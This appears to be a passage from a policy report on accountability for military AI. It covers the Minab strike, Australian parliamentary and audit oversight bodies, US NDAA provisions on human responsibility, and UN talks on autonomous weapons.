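One reading is that the existing rules were adequate and people failed to follow them. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until last year, told The Intercept (2026) that the Minab strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He said relying on outdated imagery was common, but a targeter should treat the first image only as a start. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Old data alone would not quite prove this, because the legal test is what planners could reasonably have done at the time. The case is much stronger if planners were warned to check again and had time to do so.

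The 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people, also supports this reading. The CIA had chosen the wrong building, and databases still listed the embassy's old address. No AI was involved, and that campaign was much slower than the one in Iran. Slowing the Iran campaign would not, by itself, have corrected the record on the school.

The other reading is that, at this tempo, every rule can remain formally in force while nobody has time to do what it requires. Officials reportedly bypassed the warnings at Minab for "expediency", as one would expect if the pace of work made checking seem like an obstacle. If commanders can also cite their own deadline as the reason a check was not feasible, they are required to take fewer precautions the faster they work.

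That argument is weaker for buildings than for moving targets. A commander facing incoming missiles may have only seconds, but nobody had to find and attack the Minab base within the same minute. Planners could have checked the site before the war or left it off the first day's list. Choosing a pace that leaves no time for verification can itself breach the duty of constant care. The rules can still constrain attacks at high speed, but commanders have to apply them when setting the number of targets as well as when approving each one.

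The reported facts at Minab therefore fit the first reading better, although speed may explain why people broke the rules. For Gaza, the better reading depends on whose account is accurate. If +972's sources are right, approving a name in 20 seconds was accepted practice for many targets, and the human check was little more than a formality. If the Israeli military is right, its analysts verified targets independently, and it could show this by letting an outside investigator examine the approval logs.

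For the Iran campaign, the most useful missing number is how often staff bypassed warnings about old data on other targets. If they did so only a few times, Minab was mainly a failure of discipline. If they did so hundreds of times on the first day, the campaign probably could not have kept its pace without ignoring the warnings.

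## Who checks compliance from outside

The Pentagon's logs should show how often staff in the Iran campaign bypassed warnings about old data. Outsiders can see such records only if they have the legal power to demand them, or if an official releases or leaks them.

In Australia, the first check is internal. The Department of Defence's Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre develops ways to monitor compliance, but it also "governs, manages and accelerates" the use of AI. An office with orders to speed up adoption has a reason not to look too hard for faults, so the outside bodies listed in Defence's policy are important, although Parliament did not create any of them to examine AI.

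### The Australian bodies and their powers

| Body | What it can demand | What it can publish | What follows a bad finding | AI work cited in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade | Witnesses and documents, on referred matters or Defence's annual reports | Reports to Parliament | Recommendations | Inquiries into the 2022–23 and 2023–24 annual reports |
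| Two Senate committees on the same subjects | Witnesses and documents; answers about spending at estimates hearings | Hearings and reports | Recommendations; pressure on ministers | None |
| Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Evidence on how intelligence agencies are run and funded, but not on particular operations | Reports without sensitive operational details | Recommendations | None |
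| Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | Documents, sworn answers and entry to agencies' premises | Annual reports and unclassified findings | Recommendations to the agency and its minister | A preliminary inquiry in 2024 |
| Independent National Security Legislation Monitor | Documents and sworn evidence on how security laws work | Reports without classified material | Recommendations to change the law | None |
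| Auditor-General, with the Australian National Audit Office | Documents, sworn answers and entry to premises | Audit reports, minus information whose release would harm the public interest | Recommendations, which a parliamentary committee can pursue | None |

"None" in the last column means only that the policy cites no such work. A senator may well have asked about a particular system at a hearing.

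Someone who refuses to give evidence to these bodies can be prosecuted or, if the body is a parliamentary committee, punished for contempt. But none of the bodies can fine Defence for breaking the AI policy, cancel a system's approval or order a unit to switch the system off. Parliament could do more by changing the law or cutting funds.

The Auditor-General is probably best placed to check the policy across the whole department. In February 2025 the Auditor-General published an audit that found the Australian Taxation Office's arrangements for governing AI only partly effective. A similar audit of Defence could establish how many AI systems have an Accountable Officer and how many changed hands without a record. The government could still keep parts of that audit from the public. In 2018 the Attorney-General had sections removed from an audit of the Hawkei, an army vehicle, saying that publishing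 them would harm national security.

The Inspector-General can look more deeply, but at fewer organisations. Suppose an Australian strike hit a school because of an outdated record, as reportedly happened at Minab. If the record came from the Defence Intelligence Organisation, the Inspector-General could find out who last checked it and why nobody corrected it. The Inspector-General could not normally examine the commander's decision to attack unless the prime minister asked for a wider inquiry. The 2024 work on AI was only preliminary, a step that helps an Inspector-General decide whether to hold a full inquiry.

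The Monitor examines laws rather than AI systems. That could matter for surveillance, for example if an old statute lets an agency collect data that becomes revealing only when AI analyses it.

In the invented case of the drilling lorry, where an officer approved a strike after a faulty software update, a senator could ask at an estimates hearing who the Accountable Officer was. The minister might decline to answer on security grounds, and such disputes usually end in political argument rather than punishment. No body in the table routinely examines individual strikes. That work falls to military investigators, police, courts and the Inspector-General of the ADF, who works outside the chain of command but is not on the policy's list. In 2020, after more than four years, the Inspector-General's inquiry into Afghanistan reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully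 killed 39 people.

Security clearance also limits outside oversight. Most members of the general defence committees do not see classified test results, although they can ask for private briefings. A 2024 bill proposed a statutory defence committee with access to classified information, but the policy published in March 2026 does not list one.

### Checking against a policy with few details

An auditor needs a standard to judge conduct against, and the policy seldom supplies one. If one project ran 30 trials and another ran 299, an auditor could not tell from the policy whether either had done enough. The article in The Conversation criticises the whole policy for this lack of detail. The article in The Cove criticises only its treatment of targeting, saying that the policy "does not yet define the operational standard" for commanders who receive a machine's recommendation.

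The Australian Department of Defence plans to adjust its governance "as needed", but it has no duty to tell Parliament or the public how well its staff comply. Its public web page, *Artificial intelligence*, restates the three obligations.

Britain gives outsiders somewhat more information. The UK Ministry of Defence has published the first part of its directive on dependable AI and the 2025 report on the work of its Responsible AI Senior Officers. A member of Parliament can therefore ask whether a named organisation submitted its yearly assurance statement, but cannot check whether the organisation rated a project's ethical risk correctly, because the criteria are unpublished.

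Defence could fix much of this by publishing the minimum evidence it expects for each level of risk, without revealing anything about a weapon. An auditor could then check whether a project met the standard, even if the results stayed secret.

### The 2027 defence bill in Congress

American legislators have tried to put such standards into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year and which often includes rules on other defence matters. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 act on 10 June 2026.

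*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to keep lethal force under human authority. The provision grew out of a separate bill he introduced on 4 June, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association, the committee took large parts of that bill but mostly followed another by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Republican majority accepted the wording.

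The draft keeps the Pentagon's existing phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". It also spells out what a system needs:

- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data for them to follow what it is doing;
- a way to intervene or stop it, and a fail-safe that returns it to manual control;
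- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The list would make the vague phrase about "appropriate" judgement easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a munition has an abort command. The list may also be stricter than the current directive. A radar-hunting munition with no radio link can satisfy the directive, but it is hard to see how anyone could supervise or stop it.

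The draft would write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law. It would also have the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, make sure weapons work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office by two-thirds. A repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The senators' draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. DefenseScoop reports that the draft would also permit a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with special testing powers and some power to buy equipment. A command that both buys and tests has an interest in passing its own purchases, which makes a well-staffed independent test office more important.

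The draft forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not forbid using AI in nuclear targeting, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that important gaps remain in Congress's efforts to protect civilians.

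A House Armed Services Committee print included a programme for reporting AI incidents, an update of policy on autonomous systems and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Incident reporting was among the easier ideas to agree on because both chambers wanted some form of it.

The Senate committee's draft then stalled. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that on 14 July a motion to move towards debating the bill got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. The House passed its version eight days later. Negotiators worked from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released their compromise on 8 December. The compromise was not yet law. The announcement does not mention AI, so readers would need to find the June wording in the final act before citing it as a legal requirement.

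Parts of the compromise deal with testing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports", presumably because the office removed links to its old reports in July. Another section covers a test and evaluation repository and regional test hubs.

### What the Pentagon must already tell Congress

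Congress already has rights to information that do not depend on the new bill. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) sets out three duties from earlier defence acts.

The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and explain why. It must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. If it waives the directive's review for a weapon, it must notify the committees in writing within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected length of the waiver. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

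The last duty is a useful model for Australia, whose policy has no such rule for exemptions or revisions. A rule like this would let members of Parliament notice if Defence repeatedly skipped the same check, without needing to see a weapon's test results.

A broader American check will take longer. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that "major" covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. That would exclude a tool that 80 people use to choose targets but include a popular drafting assistant. They also note that the act sets no minimum level of performance, so the Pentagon will largely write the standard it applies to itself.

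### Two more years of talks in Geneva

No international body inspects military AI. Common rules may eventually come from the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At the November 2026 conference, those states put off deciding on a binding treaty until an expert group finishes its draft in 2028.

Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a majority could not outvote the opponents.

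The dispute is mainly over whether existing IHL is enough. Supporters of a treaty argue that states wrote the laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. Russia replied that existing law already governs these weapons, and raised procedural objections. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions.

Russia is right that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon. But they do not specify how long a munition may search for targets, or whether somebody must be able to call it back. Each state decides these questions for itself, usually in secret. A treaty could set common limits, although it would not bind states that refused to join. Voluntary norms might attract more of the countries that build these weapons, but critics of those countries would have less to enforce.

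Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Supporters of such rules could still negotiate them outside the convention, as governments frustrated with it did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines.

Australia was not among the seven states that led the call for a protocol, and had not joined the 42-state statement of September 2025. In 2023 it joined the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles based on existing IHL. That record puts Australia closer to its allies than to New Zealand, but does not commit the government to a position on whatever text emerges in 2028.

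The expert group's 2025 working text covered much the same subjects as Australia's three requirements. It would prohibit weapons that nobody could use in accordance with IHL, and it called for legal reviews, testing and user training. It also referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on types of target, area and duration. States disputed parts of the wording, and the experts may change any of it. Until they finish, Australian officials have to meet the same international obligations as before the conference.

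### The summits on responsible military AI

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits are open to more kinds of participants and place fewer demands on governments. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023 and South Korea the second in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed a set of principles on matters such as human responsibility, testing and training, but the United States and China did not. Support had fallen since 2024, when about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed that summit's text.

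The process has also produced more detailed advice. GC REAIM, a commission of experts, published *Responsible By Design* (2025) after taking comments from the ICRC, Kenya's defence ministry and others. Neither the commission nor the summits can demand a government's records, but a member of Parliament can use their texts to ask a minister what the department has done to keep a promise. Australia says its policy implements the texts of 2023 and 2024, so those are the ones to ask about first. The policy does not mention the A Coruña declaration, which states had endorsed a month before the policy's release.

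### The documents to ask for

A reviewer should start with a list of every AI system in use. The Australian policy does not expressly require one, and without one Defence could choose which projects the reviewer sees. With a list, the reviewer can pick systems at random. If 20 of 200 systems have no Accountable Officer, a random sample of 30 has about a 97% chance of including at least one of those 20.

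For each system in the sample, these documents would help to judge the three requirements.

| Requirement | Document | What to check | Normally secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Legal advice and the description of use behind it | Whether troops still use the system that way | Yes |
| Lawfulness | Article 36 review, or the reason for not holding one | Whether its conditions appear in operators' instructions | Yes |
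| Values-based principles | Appointments, delegations and handover records | Whether the post was ever vacant, and whether warnings reached the next officer | Mostly internal; the post itself could be public |
| Values-based principles | Complete logs for a few outputs | Whether someone outside the project can reconstruct them | Yes, for intelligence and targeting |
| Values-based principles | Reports on bias and unintended harm | Whether anyone corrected the problems found | Often; totals for office tools could be public |
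| Proportionate controls | Risk ratings and signed acceptance | Whether the rating reflects the worst credible harm | Yes, for weapons |
| Proportionate controls | Full test reports, including failures and operators' results | Whether tests covered the version and conditions in use | Yes, for weapons |
| Proportionate controls | Incident reviews, waivers and bypassed warnings | Whether the same fault keeps returning | Details usually; totals need not be |
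| Proportionate controls | Supplier contract | Whether Defence can test the system and refuse changes | Terms often confidential; price and supplier often public |

Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who read a test report showing that software misses tanks covered with tyres could hide its tanks that way. Legal advice can reveal how a force plans to fight. But the Auditor-General and, for intelligence agencies, the Inspector-General can read classified files and publish their conclusions without the details. Journalists and researchers can request documents under freedom of information law, although the defence intelligence agencies' documents are exempt and Defence can withhold others on security grounds.

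The reviewer should check the dates on the documents before their contents. A risk acceptance signed two days after an accident is poor evidence that anyone considered the risk beforehand. The reviewer should also check that the test report, the log and the Accountable Officer's acceptance all name the same version. This check takes no technical training.

Where Defence will not release a document, a committee can still ask how many AI systems help to choose targets, how many have had a weapons review, how many reviews have been reopened because of a software update, and how often operators overrode a warning last year. An enemy would learn very little from the answers. If Defence cannot produce them, the committee will have learned that Defence does not keep these figures.
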